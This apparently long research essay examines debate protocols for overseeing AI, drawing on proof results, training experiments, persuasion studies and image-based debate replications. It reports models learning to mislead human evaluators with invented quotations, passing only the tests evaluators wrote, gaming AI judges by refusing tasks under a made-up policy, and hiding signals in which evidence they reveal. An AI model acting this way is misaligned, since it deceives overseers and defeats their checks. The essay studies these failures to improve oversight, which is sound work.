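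Doubly-efficient debate requires a complete argument that people could check and that is short enough to write out. It also relies on people judging the individual steps correctly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens if human judgement is systematically wrong about some questions, and judge hacking exploits such errors.

### Asking the opponent for probabilities

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, return to recursion but change the opponent's job. The prover, Alice, answers the question and breaks it down. The estimator, Bob, doesn't have to find the false step and only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true. The debate runs as follows:

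1. Alice answers yes or no, and Bob estimates the probability that the answer is yes. Alice earns a small reward that is larger, on average, the more probability Bob gives to her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the question into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another. If these imply a different probability for the original question, Alice gains when she named the direction of the error correctly and loses when she got it wrong.
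4. Alice chooses a subclaim, and the debaters repeat steps 2 and 3 for it.
5. When they reach a subclaim that a person can judge, the protocol compares Bob's probability with the human verdict.

In the last round, Alice's reward is a(v − p), where p is Bob's probability, v is 1 if the person judges the subclaim true and 0 if not, and a is +1 if Alice said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". Bob's reward is the negative of Alice's.

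Now suppose that Alice makes the false 100-step argument. Bob knows that exactly one step is false, so he gives the conclusion a probability of 0 and each step a probability of 99%. These estimates are consistent, so Alice gains nothing from comparing them. She can choose a step and say that 99% is too low. She then gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the remaining case, which averages out to zero. The argument that won 99% of ordinary debates now earns her nothing. (The proof allows only a few subclaims per round, because Bob's computation grows exponentially with their number, so a real debate would spread the steps over several rounds.)

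Alice still chooses which subclaim to debate, but she can no longer win just by choosing her strongest one. If Bob already believes that heart deaths fell, she gains almost nothing by choosing that subclaim. To earn a substantial reward, she has to find one whose probability he has misjudged.

Bob can also use small doubts dishonestly. Even if all 100 steps are true, he can give each one a 99% chance of being true and claim that the conclusion must be false, although each estimate is off by only one percentage point. The protocol therefore guarantees success for an honest prover only if its argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever every subclaim is given at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. The chain of 100 steps has ρ = 100, because a 1% chance of error in each step can make the conclusion certain to be wrong.

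Arguments that rest on many pieces of evidence can be much more stable. Suppose 60 of 90 studies find that a drug works, and Alice claims that a majority do. At least 15 of the 60 would have to be wrong to overturn her claim. Choosing those 15 at random gives each of the 60 a 25% chance of being wrong, so ρ = 4.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two main results for a debate with d rounds of breaking down claims. If Alice knows the answers to all her subclaims and her argument is ρ-stable, she can earn an average of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does. But for any strategy Alice might use, some Bob with a limited amount of extra computation can hold her average reward to at most:

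(share of her answers that are correct) / ρ^(d+1) + η

η is a margin that Bob can shrink by using more computation. The limit on a dishonest Alice holds even if her argument is unstable. Together, the results mean Alice does best by answering correctly, as long as Bob has adapted to her strategy. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating Bob several times in training for every update to Alice.

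The reward for being right can be very small. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, an Alice who is always right can earn 1/256, or about 0.0039. If she is right 90% of the time, she can earn at most about 0.0035 plus η. Training would have to detect this difference of 0.0004 even though a single final round can bring a gain or loss of up to 1.

The proof has other limits. It shows that a good enough Bob exists, but the procedure it uses to construct him needs the correct answers, so developers can't run it. It concerns average rewards rather than the verdict on each question. An earlier version of the paper had an incorrect definition of stability and an error in its main theorem, which the July 2026 version corrects. An honest Alice isn't guaranteed to succeed if her only correct arguments are unstable, as mathematical proofs often are. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that software could check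 mathematical subclaims instead, and they leave for future work the problems of systematic human errors and information hidden in subclaims.

The most important assumption for style normalization may be that everyone already knows the rule for getting from the subclaims to the conclusion. In the drug debate, the rule would be that total deaths depend on heart deaths, stroke deaths and all other causes, so Alice could not leave out the strokes. A debate in ordinary language has no such rule unless someone supplies it. If Alice can suggest that lower heart deaths are enough to show that the drug saves lives, she can mislead the judge even if Bob's probabilities are perfect.

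### An attempt to train the protocol

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to play prover-estimator debate. The questions came from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that are often several thousand words long. Larger language models replaced human judgement, checking each final subclaim several times and taking a majority vote.

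They updated the estimator in every iteration using the Brier score, the squared difference between a predicted probability and the truth (0 or 1). Lower scores are better, and an estimator that always predicts 50% scores 0.25. They updated the prover every fifth iteration by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for finding subclaims where the estimator was wrong and for breaking questions down in ways that led to correct answers. This schedule roughly followed the recommendation to let the estimator adapt first.

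Neither the prover nor the estimator clearly learned its role. With the 1-billion-parameter model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. The measured distance between the prover and the original model stayed almost flat. With the larger models, the estimator's scores still fluctuated heavily, and the prover's reward stayed near zero. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave probabilities close to 50% even though it could read the passage.

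Guan and Hou conclude that models can't learn from the theory's incentives through standard training, and that scale is not the only reason. They also say that the debaters settled into uninformative play or exploited the estimator's weaknesses. The flat measurements fit uninformative play better, since a prover that barely changed can't have learned much about exploiting the estimator. Scale may matter more than they allow. The models were very small, the debates were shallow, and the models standing in for human judgement gave noisy verdicts. Training the largest model for only 120 iterations took four days and 200 GB of memory.

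They did not measure obfuscation or normalize the debaters' style. They planned comparisons with ordinary recursive debate and with a model that answers directly, but they report no results for either. Their experiment shows that the protocol is hard to train at this scale, but it can't show whether a prover that did learn would turn to selection and framing.

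## How training pressure shifts when style stops paying

The removal and redirection hypotheses differ on where a debater's effort goes once style no longer wins verdicts. Economists have modeled the same problem in the workplace.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, ask how an employer should reward a worker who has several tasks. One of their examples is paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics expect teachers paid this way to drill the basic skills tested in exams and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

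In the model, the worker chooses how much effort to put into each task, t₁ to tₙ, at a personal cost C. The employer can't see the effort and pays according to imperfect measures of it. In the simplest case, each measure reflects one task and earns the worker αᵢ per unit. The worker then chooses the efforts that maximize:

α₁t₁ + … + αₙtₙ − C(t₁, …, tₙ)

For a debater, the judge's reactions set the pay rates, and training does the maximizing.

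The effect of cutting one task's pay rate to zero depends on the worker's cost of effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom mainly study the case where this cost depends only on total effort, so a worker who is paid less for one task moves effort to the others. If each task instead has its own separate cost, such as ½tᵢ², the worker sets effort tᵢ equal to the pay rate αᵢ, and cutting the pay for one task reduces effort on that task but doesn't change effort on the others.

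Holmstrom and Milgrom show that an employer can encourage a task either by paying more for it or by paying less for competing tasks. Style normalization works in the second way, but it can't direct the freed effort towards sound evidence, because misleading selection of evidence may still be rewarded. They also show that a fixed wage can be the best contract when important parts of a job are hard to measure. The equivalent in debate would be to train less hard on the verdict when the judge can't tell sound evidence from misleading selection.

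### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, a debater divides its effort among sound evidence, style and misleading selection, and the squares of the three efforts must add up to 1. The judge's score adds the efforts with weights of 1, 2 and 1. The debater scores highest when each effort is proportional to its weight, and that score is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. An honest debater can score √(1 + 4 + 1) = 2.45. A dishonest debater has no sound evidence to present, so it can score only √(4 + 1) = 2.24.

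Normalization sets the weight on style to zero. The table shows the result, then repeats the comparison for a judge who gives the dishonest debater's selection a weight of 1.5.

| Weight on dishonest selection | Style | Honest score | Dishonest score | Honest lead | Dishonest effort on selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Counts | 2.45 | 2.24 | 0.21 | 0.45 |
| 1 | Normalized | 1.41 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
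| 1.5 | Counts | 2.45 | 2.50 | −0.05 | 0.60 |
| 1.5 | Normalized | 1.41 | 1.50 | −0.09 | 1.00 |

In the first case, the dishonest debater more than doubles its effort on misleading selection, but the judge is still better off because the honest debater's lead nearly doubles. In the second case, the dishonest debater was already slightly ahead, and normalization increases its lead.

The honest debater scores higher if the dishonest debater's weight on selection is below √2 (about 1.41), the most an honest debater can score without style. Style can't change who leads because it adds 4 to both sums of squares, but removing it widens any gap between the two scores.

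This would change if style helped one side more than the other. In the first case, if dishonest debaters were better stylists and their style had a weight of 2.5, they would lead by 0.24 before normalization and trail by 0.41 after it. If honest debaters were the better stylists, normalization could put the dishonest side ahead.

The honest debater also puts more effort into misleading selection, up from 0.41 to 0.71, because the judge rewards the tactic whichever side uses it. A debater with the right answer may still hide a fact that weakens its case, so counting misleading omissions after training can't show by itself whether the judge is worse off. That depends on how much the judge rewards the omissions compared with sound evidence.

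### What style and selection compete for

Under a word limit, a debater's style and its selection of facts compete for words. A sentence about "a breakthrough for families everywhere" takes up space that could hold another fact. But a confident tone may need no extra words, in which case removing it frees no space. Without a word limit, it isn't obvious that style and fact selection compete for anything, since AI models don't get tired.

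They can also compete for influence over training. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses GRPO, a common method in which a model writes several responses to the same request and a judge scores them. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each score, then divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores vary. The model then learns to write more responses like those with high adjusted scores.

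Suppose differences in style give the scores a standard deviation of 2, and independent differences in selection give them a standard deviation of 1. The overall standard deviation is √5 ≈ 2.24. If training divides scores by their standard deviation, a response of average style that gains one point through clever selection has an adjusted score of 1/2.24 ≈ 0.45. When normalization removes the differences in style, the standard deviation falls to 1 and the same response has an adjusted score of 1. Training then pushes more than twice as hard towards clever selection, although the judge reacts to it as before. It also pushes harder towards any sound evidence that the judge rewards. A training method that doesn't divide scores by their standard deviation wouldn't produce this effect.

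### Length and the training of single models

Debaters trained under word limits provide a closer test of these ideas, but single models show what training does when nobody can reply. Many of these models learn from a reward model, a program that predicts how people would rate a response. Length was an early problem. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 experiment in which a model trained on a reward model based on votes from the website StackExchange learned to write longer, lower-quality responses.

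A length-corrected reward model is meant to prevent this by estimating how much length raises a response's score and subtracting that amount. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, it stops rewarding one task and keeps rewarding the others. Shorter responses after the correction show that padding is no longer rewarded, but not that the responses are more accurate. The correction may also discourage useful content. If 100 extra words usually add half a point, a model that uses 100 words to give the stroke figures gains only if they raise the uncorrected score by more than half a point.

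Wen and colleagues point out that developers can usually recognize padding and similar failures by reading a few responses. In their own experiments, they looked for failures that people would miss.

### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Wen and colleagues trained one small language model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. The first model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. They trained it once with a reward model based on people's judgments of such arguments and once with a reward model based on general preferences between chatbot responses. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, which resembled the tests people wrote when checking programs.

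People then judged the models' work from before and after training. For the reading questions, 35 evaluators could read the passage but had only three minutes per question. For the programs, 10 students had ten minutes each and could run their own tests. The last two columns of the table show how often evaluators accepted wrong answers or programs.

| Task and reward | Increase in approval, percentage points | Wrong work accepted before training | Wrong work accepted after training |
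|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the share of correct work barely changed. Evaluators' overall error rate also rose, for example from 42.9% to 58.5% with the reward model based on judgments of arguments.

The evaluators' comments suggest that much of this persuasion came from content. After training, the reading model argued more consistently for wrong answers, picked passages that seemed to support them, and made up more convincing evidence. In one case, it argued that open-access publishing would increase publishers' funds and invented quotations about billions of dollars in benefits to national economies. These figures convinced the evaluator, though they would not have supported the answer even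 if they had been real. Verifying the quotations would have exposed them as invented, but it would not catch a real passage taken out of context.

Programs contain no persuasive prose, but after training, some wrong programs passed every test the evaluators wrote. One of these passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's full set of tests, while a wrong program from before training passed 58.3% but failed the evaluator's first test. Training had improved what evaluators checked without improving the rest. Programs written after training were also harder to read, with more complicated structures and fewer separate functions. A formatting tool could standardize their layout but could not easily simplify their structure.

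Wen and colleagues also trained the models with a reward only for correct answers or programs. The share of wrong work that evaluators accepted then rose much less than it did with a reward for approval, and the reading model's arguments were often so unconvincing that evaluators chose "unsure". This suggests that the reward for approval caused most of the problem. However, correctness can't be rewarded directly on the questions that debate is meant for. The experiments also didn't normalize style, so we can't tell how much of the increase would remain in plain prose.

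### A trick that survived a correction for style

Liu and colleagues studied tasks with no single right answer, such as writing essays. They treated a large AI model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard and trained smaller AI judges to predict its scores from 0 to 9. Some judges gave a score immediately, while others first reasoned in writing. The judges' scores then served as the reward for training other models.

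On a fixed set of responses, judges that scored immediately and judges that reasoned first seemed about equally good. On a scale where 100 means perfect agreement with the large model, an immediate judge with 14 billion parameters reached 87.8, and a reasoning judge with 4 billion reached 85.9. In training, however, models trained with immediate judges eventually received nearly perfect scores from those judges, while their scores from the large model fell. When models were trained with reasoning judges, their scores from both the judges and the large model rose.

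When Liu and colleagues read the responses, they found that this apparent success came from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters that had learned to refuse requests. Its responses cited an invented platform policy that prohibited the task, then added an assessment that praised the refusal. When a user asked for an essay on habits that lead to success, the response cited a rule against writing essays about habits. The large model gave this response 9 out of 9. Liu and colleagues found the same strategy in all of the more than 100 responses they inspected.

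In preliminary runs, models had produced text designed to manipulate the judge, so Liu and colleagues told the judges to give such text a very low score and clearly marked where each response began and ended. Training still produced a trick that worked, and further changes to the instructions did not help the large model detect it. This fits the redirection hypothesis, although Liu and colleagues warned the judges about manipulation rather than restricting style.

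The trick also worked on Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a different judge, GPT-4.1, compares each response with a baseline model's. Arena-Hard can adjust its scores statistically for style features such as length and formatting. The table shows the results for two versions of the Llama model. Liu and colleagues trained one with a judge that scored single responses and the other with a judge that compared pairs.

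| Training judge and test | Score without style adjustment | Score with style adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Single responses, creative writing | 85.6% | 89.6% |
| Single responses, hard prompts | 34.4% | 39.1% |
| Pairs, creative writing | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Pairs, hard prompts | 97.2% | 86.2% |

The adjustment lowered the scores of the model trained on pairs by 8 to 11 points, but that model still ranked second to OpenAI's o3 on both tests. The other model's scores rose. Most of the advantage therefore did not come from the features the adjustment covers. But Liu and colleagues applied it after training, so the model had no chance to adapt to it.

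The model trained on pairs also used framing, by adding requirements to the user's request that its own response met and the other response might not. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as the user's own requirements. A rewriter that preserves claims would probably keep both the invented requirements and the invented policy. In a debate, Bob could point out that the user never asked for those requirements.

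### Persuading people with more claims

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of how AI models persuade people. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK discussed political issues with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a given position. The participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. The researchers also rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims using an AI fact-checker, which they compared with professional fact-checkers.

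Researchers instructed the models to use different strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values. Providing a lot of facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points when the models were told only to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Differences in the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion across all experimental conditions.

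The models were less accurate when they made more claims. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to focus on information, and fewer than 10 with the other strategies. The share of claims that were accurate was 62% when it focused on information, compared with 78% otherwise. These figures imply that focusing on information roughly doubled the number of accurate claims listeners heard but more than quadrupled the number of inaccurate ones.

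Hackenburg and colleagues also optimized models directly for persuasion. They trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, a language model wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect, a form of best-of-N. For open-source models, this increased persuasion by 2.3 points, added about one claim per conversation, and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points.

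The inaccurate claims may have accompanied the extra persuasion without causing it. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but did not become significantly more persuasive. The total number of claims mattered, but the number of inaccurate ones had no clear additional effect. So if a debater learns to make more claims because quantity impresses the judge, its accuracy could fall even if the judge never rewards a claim for being false.

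Rewriting these claims in a neutral tone would not change how many there are, but a length limit would reduce the number. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested such a limit in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which compared AI models with skilled human persuaders. The AI models were 4.6 points more persuasive than 56 elite competitive debaters. After 43 of the debaters practiced against the AI and studied what it would have said in their place, it still led by 4.1 points.

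The researchers then instructed the AI to write replies about as long as the debaters' and delayed its replies to match their speed. Its average reply fell from 294 words to 55, and its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The researchers applied both limits together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

Under the length limit, the AI made about two thirds fewer claims, but its persuasive effect fell by only about 30%, from roughly 14 points to just under 10. Perhaps later claims add less than earlier ones, or perhaps the AI kept its most persuasive claims. The second explanation would make selection more important under a length limit, but we can't tell from this study which explanation is right. The AI was also instructed to follow the limit rather than trained under it, so the result can't show whether it would have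 learned another way to persuade.

In the 2026 study, the AI used fewer words of emphasis and certainty than the human persuaders, but it also hedged less, and these differences did not explain its lead. Deleting emphasis would probably have made little difference. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally strongly associated with persuasion, and participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of inaccurate claims (a correlation of 0.05).

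These participants gave opinions on policy and had no opponent to warn them about false or missing facts. In a debate, a length limit might help Bob by leaving him 12 claims to check instead of 37, though it would also shorten his reply.

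## Experiments with pictures instead of words

A persuader held to a length limit may keep its most persuasive claims, but in ordinary language it is hard to separate the choice of claims from their wording. Experiments with pictures avoid this problem. The debaters see the whole picture, the judge starts with none of it, and each move shows the judge part of the actual picture. Pixels have no tone, and the rules fix how many the judge sees, so style normalization has nothing to remove. Apart from naming an answer, debaters can influence the judge only by choosing which parts to reveal.

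### The 2018 digit game

Irving and colleagues ran the first of these experiments on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. Their judge was a neural network they had trained to recognize digits from a few random pixels, all taken from the digit rather than the black background. They then kept the judge fixed.

One debater named the true digit and the other named a false one. They took turns revealing pixels of the digit, and the judge chose whichever answer it scored higher. The debaters were search programs that tried 10,000 continuations before each move. The dishonest debater got nine attempts at each image, one for each false digit, and the honest debater lost if any of them convinced the judge.

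| Pixels revealed | Judge accuracy, random pixels | Honest wins, liar can change its answer | Honest wins, liar commits to one digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The third column gives the fairest comparison with random pixels, because in both cases the judge chooses among all ten digits. Having two opposing debaters select the pixels added 11.5 points with four pixels and 15 points with six. The rest of the improvement came from making the liar commit to one answer in advance.

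Irving and colleagues suggest that a picture is more likely to contain pixels that convincingly show the truth than pixels that convincingly support a lie. In one of their games, Alice tries to pass off a 5 as a 6 by tracing the curve at the bottom. Bob reveals pixels in the top right corner, where most 6s have none.

The lies that succeeded were mostly claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9. It was especially easy to make a 5 look like an 8, or a 4 like a 9. The best way to show that a digit isn't an 8 is to reveal a black gap where an 8 would have a line. The honest debater could see the gap but couldn't reveal it, because the rules didn't allow debaters to reveal black pixels.

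Irving and colleagues compared debate only with random pixels. They had no consultancy condition, so their results can't show how much the opponent contributed.

### Adding a consultant

This comparison comes from an August 2026 replication. The experimenters divided each picture into 36 cells and showed the judge four of them, which allows 58,905 different selections. They used three image collections with ten classes each: MNIST, FashionMNIST (clothing), and CIFAR-10 (small color photographs). They also made a "whitened" version of each collection by removing the simplest statistical differences between classes, for six datasets in total.

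The experimenters trained a small network on random selections of four cells to act as the judge. Its accuracy ranged from 31% to 67%, depending on the dataset. It did much better when they picked the four cells that best supported the answer of a network that had seen the whole picture, coming within 2.3 points of that network's accuracy on every dataset.

In consultancy, the agent names a class and reveals the four cells that make the judge most confident in it. In debate, a proposer names a class, and then the proposer and a critic each reveal two cells. They either reveal both cells in one turn each or alternate single cells over four turns. With the frozen judge, the experimenters calculated the best play exactly by checking every possible sequence of moves.

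The researchers measured both proposer accuracy and judge accuracy. They gave more weight to proposer accuracy (counting a consultant as a proposer) because people would use the agent's answer once the system was deployed.

### Dialing the pressure with quantilizers

The experimenters also wanted to see what happens as agents get better at exploiting the judge. They used quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed as a safer alternative to agents that always take the highest-scoring action. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a person might take. It ranks them by expected score and picks one at random from the top n percent.

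This limits how much harm a bad scoring rule can do. An agent that picks from the top 10% is at most ten times as likely to take any given action as it would be under the trusted distribution, so the expected harm is at most ten times as high. Suppose that 59 of the 58,905 selections of cells, about 0.1%, badly mislead the judge. An agent will choose one of these at most about 1% of the time if it picks from the top 10% of selections, and at most about 10% of the time if it picks from the top 1%. An agent that always takes the best-scoring selection might choose a misleading one every time.

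In the replication, the trusted distribution was random cells. The experimenters quantilized the choice of cells but not of class, since picking classes at random would have produced mostly wrong answers. At the weakest setting, a consultant reveals four random cells and names the class that the judge would score highest on average across all 58,905 selections. The experimenters call this setting zero capability, but the consultant is still fairly accurate because averaging cancels out many of the judge's errors. On MNIST, it was right 93.5% of the time, while the judge was right 60.6% of the time when it saw a single random selection.

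The table shows proposer accuracy against the frozen judge. Debate at its weakest setting gives the same answers as consultancy, so the second column applies to both.

| Dataset | Weakest agents | Strongest consultant | Strongest debaters, two turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 93.5% | 90.4% | 95.3% |
| MNIST, whitened | 94.7% | 72.0% | 93.0% |
| FashionMNIST | 79.4% | 72.6% | 79.5% |
| FashionMNIST, whitened | 72.5% | 50.6% | 73.3% |
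| CIFAR-10 | 49.1% | 40.9% | 47.8% |
| CIFAR-10, whitened | 44.4% | 31.5% | 40.3% |

As the consultant grew stronger, its answers became less accurate on every dataset, by 3.1 to 22.8 points. It was rewarded only for the judge's confidence, and it found cells that made wrong classes look convincing. This is direct evidence that pressure to persuade can do harm through selection alone. It supports part of the redirection hypothesis, but these agents searched for their moves and never went through a change of training from style to selection.

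Debate prevented most of this loss. Its accuracy stayed roughly flat, and at full strength it was 4.8 to 22.9 points ahead of consultancy. However, even the best setting with equally strong debaters was at most 2.9 points ahead of the weakest agents. The experimenters conclude that the critic mainly kept the proposer away from the rare selections that fool the judge. It did little to bring out better evidence, and on most datasets debate remained well below the accuracy possible with the whole picture.

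Judge accuracy, by contrast, rose on five of the six datasets as the consultant got better at choosing cells, then fell as the consultant began to exploit the judge. It peaked 78% to 95% of the way to full strength. On the sixth, MNIST, it kept rising to the end. A moderate amount of persuasion therefore helped the judge read the evidence, even as the consultant's own answers got worse. When each protocol used its best setting, consultancy had the higher judge accuracy on four datasets.

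A stronger critic made the proposer's answers slightly more accurate on nearly every dataset, but it made the judge's guesses worse. The critic supplies two of the four cells in a debate and tries to lower the judge's confidence in the proposer's class, which leaves little evidence for the right answer. Someone who measured only judge accuracy could conclude that the critic was harmful, even though it made the proposer's answers more reliable.

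### Judges that learn how the evidence was chosen

The frozen judge had learned from random cells, so it treated chosen cells as if they were random. Unraveling requires a judge that accounts for how agents choose cells. The experimenters trained new judges on the cells that agents selected, using the true class as the label. The agents then chose their cells again to suit the updated judge.

They tried three scoring rules for debate:

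- Under the asymmetric rule, the critic names no class and only tries to lower the judge's score for the proposer's class.
- Under the symmetric rule, the critic names a class right after the proposer, and each debater wants its own class to score higher than the other's.
- Under the late-commitment rule, the critic names a class only after all the cells are visible.

Other judges, trained as controls, saw the selected cells without knowing which debater had revealed them. The table shows the results on MNIST for judges that did not know which classes the agents had named.

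| Protocol | Judge accuracy | Judge accuracy, cells shuffled | Proposer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 95.8% | – | – |
| Asymmetric, two turns | 92.3% | 87.0% | 92.6% |
| Asymmetric, four turns | 85.2% | 73.7% | 86.8% |
| Symmetric, two turns | 58.4% | 57.9% | 93.8% |
| Symmetric, four turns | 58.6% | 57.8% | 88.6% |
| Late commitment, two turns | 87.8% | 86.8% | 88.1% |
| Late commitment, four turns | 81.4% | 72.5% | 84.6% |

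Consultancy did best. Once the judge had learned to expect selected evidence, an opponent no longer improved its accuracy.

The symmetric rule failed because the critic often named the same class as the proposer. Neither debater could then gain anything by choosing which cells to reveal, so the judge did slightly worse than with random cells. The proposer was still usually right. A debate in words could fail in a similar way if Bob agreed with Alice at the start and both then stopped giving useful reasons.

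Under the asymmetric rule, judges were 5 to 12 points more accurate when they knew who had revealed each cell. The experimenters point out that the judges didn't know the proposer's class and may have used this information only to work out what it was, so the improvement doesn't prove that they understood the contest.

When a second set of judges knew which class the agent had named, the difference between debate and consultancy nearly disappeared. On MNIST, judge accuracy was 94.4% in consultancy and between 93.3% and 94.1% in two-turn debates. On whitened FashionMNIST, it was 75.5% in consultancy and between 75.3% and 76.1% in two-turn debates. In a smaller run on CIFAR-10, accuracy was about one point higher in two-turn debates, a difference the experimenters judged not statistically significant. Shuffling the cells changed these judges' accuracy by at most 2.4 points and sometimes improved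 it.

Judge accuracy and proposer accuracy were almost identical in these runs because the judge had learned to accept most of the agent's claims. A judge that accepted every claim with equal confidence would give the agent no incentive to name the true class. The judge must therefore have lowered its confidence often enough when the cells didn't fit the claim to make false claims a poor strategy on most pictures.

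Four-turn debates did worse than two-turn debates in nearly all the runs with trained judges, and the experimenters found no clear explanation. Part of the reason may be that, to save computation, agents considered only six candidate cells at each turn of the four-turn debates, compared with 36 candidate pairs at each turn of the shorter debates. With the frozen judge, where agents considered every move, the two lengths gave nearly the same proposer accuracy.

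Because the search was limited, the trained judges also faced less pressure than the frozen one. Their consultants considered at most 1,296 selections per picture, about 2% of the total. Stronger selection had made answers worse with the frozen judge, but the available evidence suggests that it would not have done so with the trained judges. When consultants on whitened FashionMNIST considered 1,296 selections instead of 324, accuracy rose from 73.6% to 76.6%, and a similar increase in selections on CIFAR-10 raised it from 44.9% to 47.0%. Each figure comes from a separately trained judge, so chance may account for some of the difference.

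An early version of the experiment failed because it trained judges only to tell whether the proposer's claim was correct. For ten of the thirteen judges, proposer accuracy fell to about 10%, the level of random guessing, even though the judges' training error fell steadily. Such a judge can presumably achieve low error by correctly rejecting claims that are nearly always false.

### When a trained judge stops learning

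A trained judge might still fail if it stopped learning while the persuader continued. Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested this with a single persuader in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*. Each picture was a grid of red and blue squares containing one plus sign. The judge had to decide whether the plus was blue but could look at only part of the picture, and the persuader told it where to look. The persuader always argued for blue, so if the plus was red, it pointed to the patch that looked most like a blue plus.

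After training, Anil and colleagues froze the judge and trained the persuader further. They also bypassed the persuader and searched directly for messages that would fool the judge. The judge still accepted every true claim, and it scored 1.0 and 0.99 in the two tests of resistance to false ones. Another judge, trained with a persuader that always told the truth, had never needed to check what it was shown and scored 0 in both tests.

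So a frozen judge can resist a lone persuader if it learned from one that sometimes lied. But the task was easy, because a single patch settles the question and the judge can recognize a plus once it looks in the right place. The drug debate has no single piece of evidence like that, since the heart figures alone don't settle the question.

### Evidence that works as a code

Another risk is that a judge trained together with an agent that selects evidence can develop a code with it, which a frozen judge can't do. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with pictures of boats and islands that all contain both sea and sky. A helpful selector, Merlin, reveals sea for boats and sky for islands. The judge, Arthur, soon classifies every picture correctly, although the presence of sea or sky doesn't distinguish boats from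 islands.

An adversary, Morgana, can make the code fail by revealing only sky from a picture of a boat, which leads Arthur to wrongly answer "island". Because Arthur can answer "don't know", he learns to do so whenever he sees only sea or sky. Merlin then has to reveal parts of the picture that distinguish boats from islands.

Wäldchen and colleagues tested this on census records by training a classifier to accept only men. Merlin could reveal one of 12 facts about each person, and they penalized Merlin for revealing the person's sex. When they didn't train Arthur to resist Morgana, Merlin switched to revealing education for men and working hours for women, and the discrimination continued. With that training, Merlin openly revealed sex again under a moderate penalty. Under a heavy penalty, Merlin hid it, but Arthur's accuracy fell to 45%, about the level of guessing.

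The first result is a small, clear example of redirection. The penalty blocked one way of sending a message, and training shifted the same message into the choice of which innocent-looking facts to present. Style normalization could have a similar effect if a judge and its debaters trained together.

Wäldchen and colleagues also proved how much protection the adversary gives. Let ε₁ be Arthur's error rate with Merlin's evidence and ε₂ the rate at which Morgana fools him, each taken for the class where it is higher. If the two classes are equally common, the average chance that another picture containing the same evidence belongs to the same class is at least:

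1 − ε₁ − kε₂ / (1 − ε₁ + kε₂)

Here k equals κ/α. α measures how well Morgana finds misleading evidence compared with how well Merlin uses the same kinds of evidence. κ measures how far features that are spread across many pictures of one class are concentrated in a few pictures of the other, as happens in some datasets, which leaves Morgana few chances to exploit them. With both error rates at 5% and k = 1, the guarantee is 90%. If Morgana is only a fifth as good as Merlin, k rises to 5 and the guarantee drops to 74%, even though Arthur's measured accuracy is the same. His accuracy is therefore reassuring only if Morgana is about as capable as Merlin.

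### From cells to sentences

The critic in the 2026 replication saw the whole picture and could find the best reply to every move against the frozen judge. A trained language model will miss some omissions, so debate in words will probably protect a frozen judge less well than debate with pictures did. The runs with weaker critics slightly support this prediction, but even the weakest of those critics could see every cell.

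Debate may also be more useful with text than with pictures, because random evidence is a worse fallback. Random cells from a picture usually point towards the right class, which is why the weakest agents were so hard to beat. But the experimenters note that random lines from a book rarely answer a question about it. People then have to rely on selected evidence, so an opponent that limits the abuse of that evidence becomes more valuable.

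Words also let debaters argue about what a piece of evidence means. Irving and colleagues tried this informally with people who argued over whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. For example, Alice says a spot is the cat's green eye, and Bob, who is lying, has to call it a blade of grass. Alice replies that there would then also be green at the top or bottom of the surrounding rectangle, so Bob has to invent another explanation. The honest debater usually won, even though the players often limited how quickly the judge could ask for information to give the liar a fair chance. Interpretation helped the honest side here because every false explanation had to fit the rest of the picture, whereas few facts in the drug debate constrain each other so tightly.

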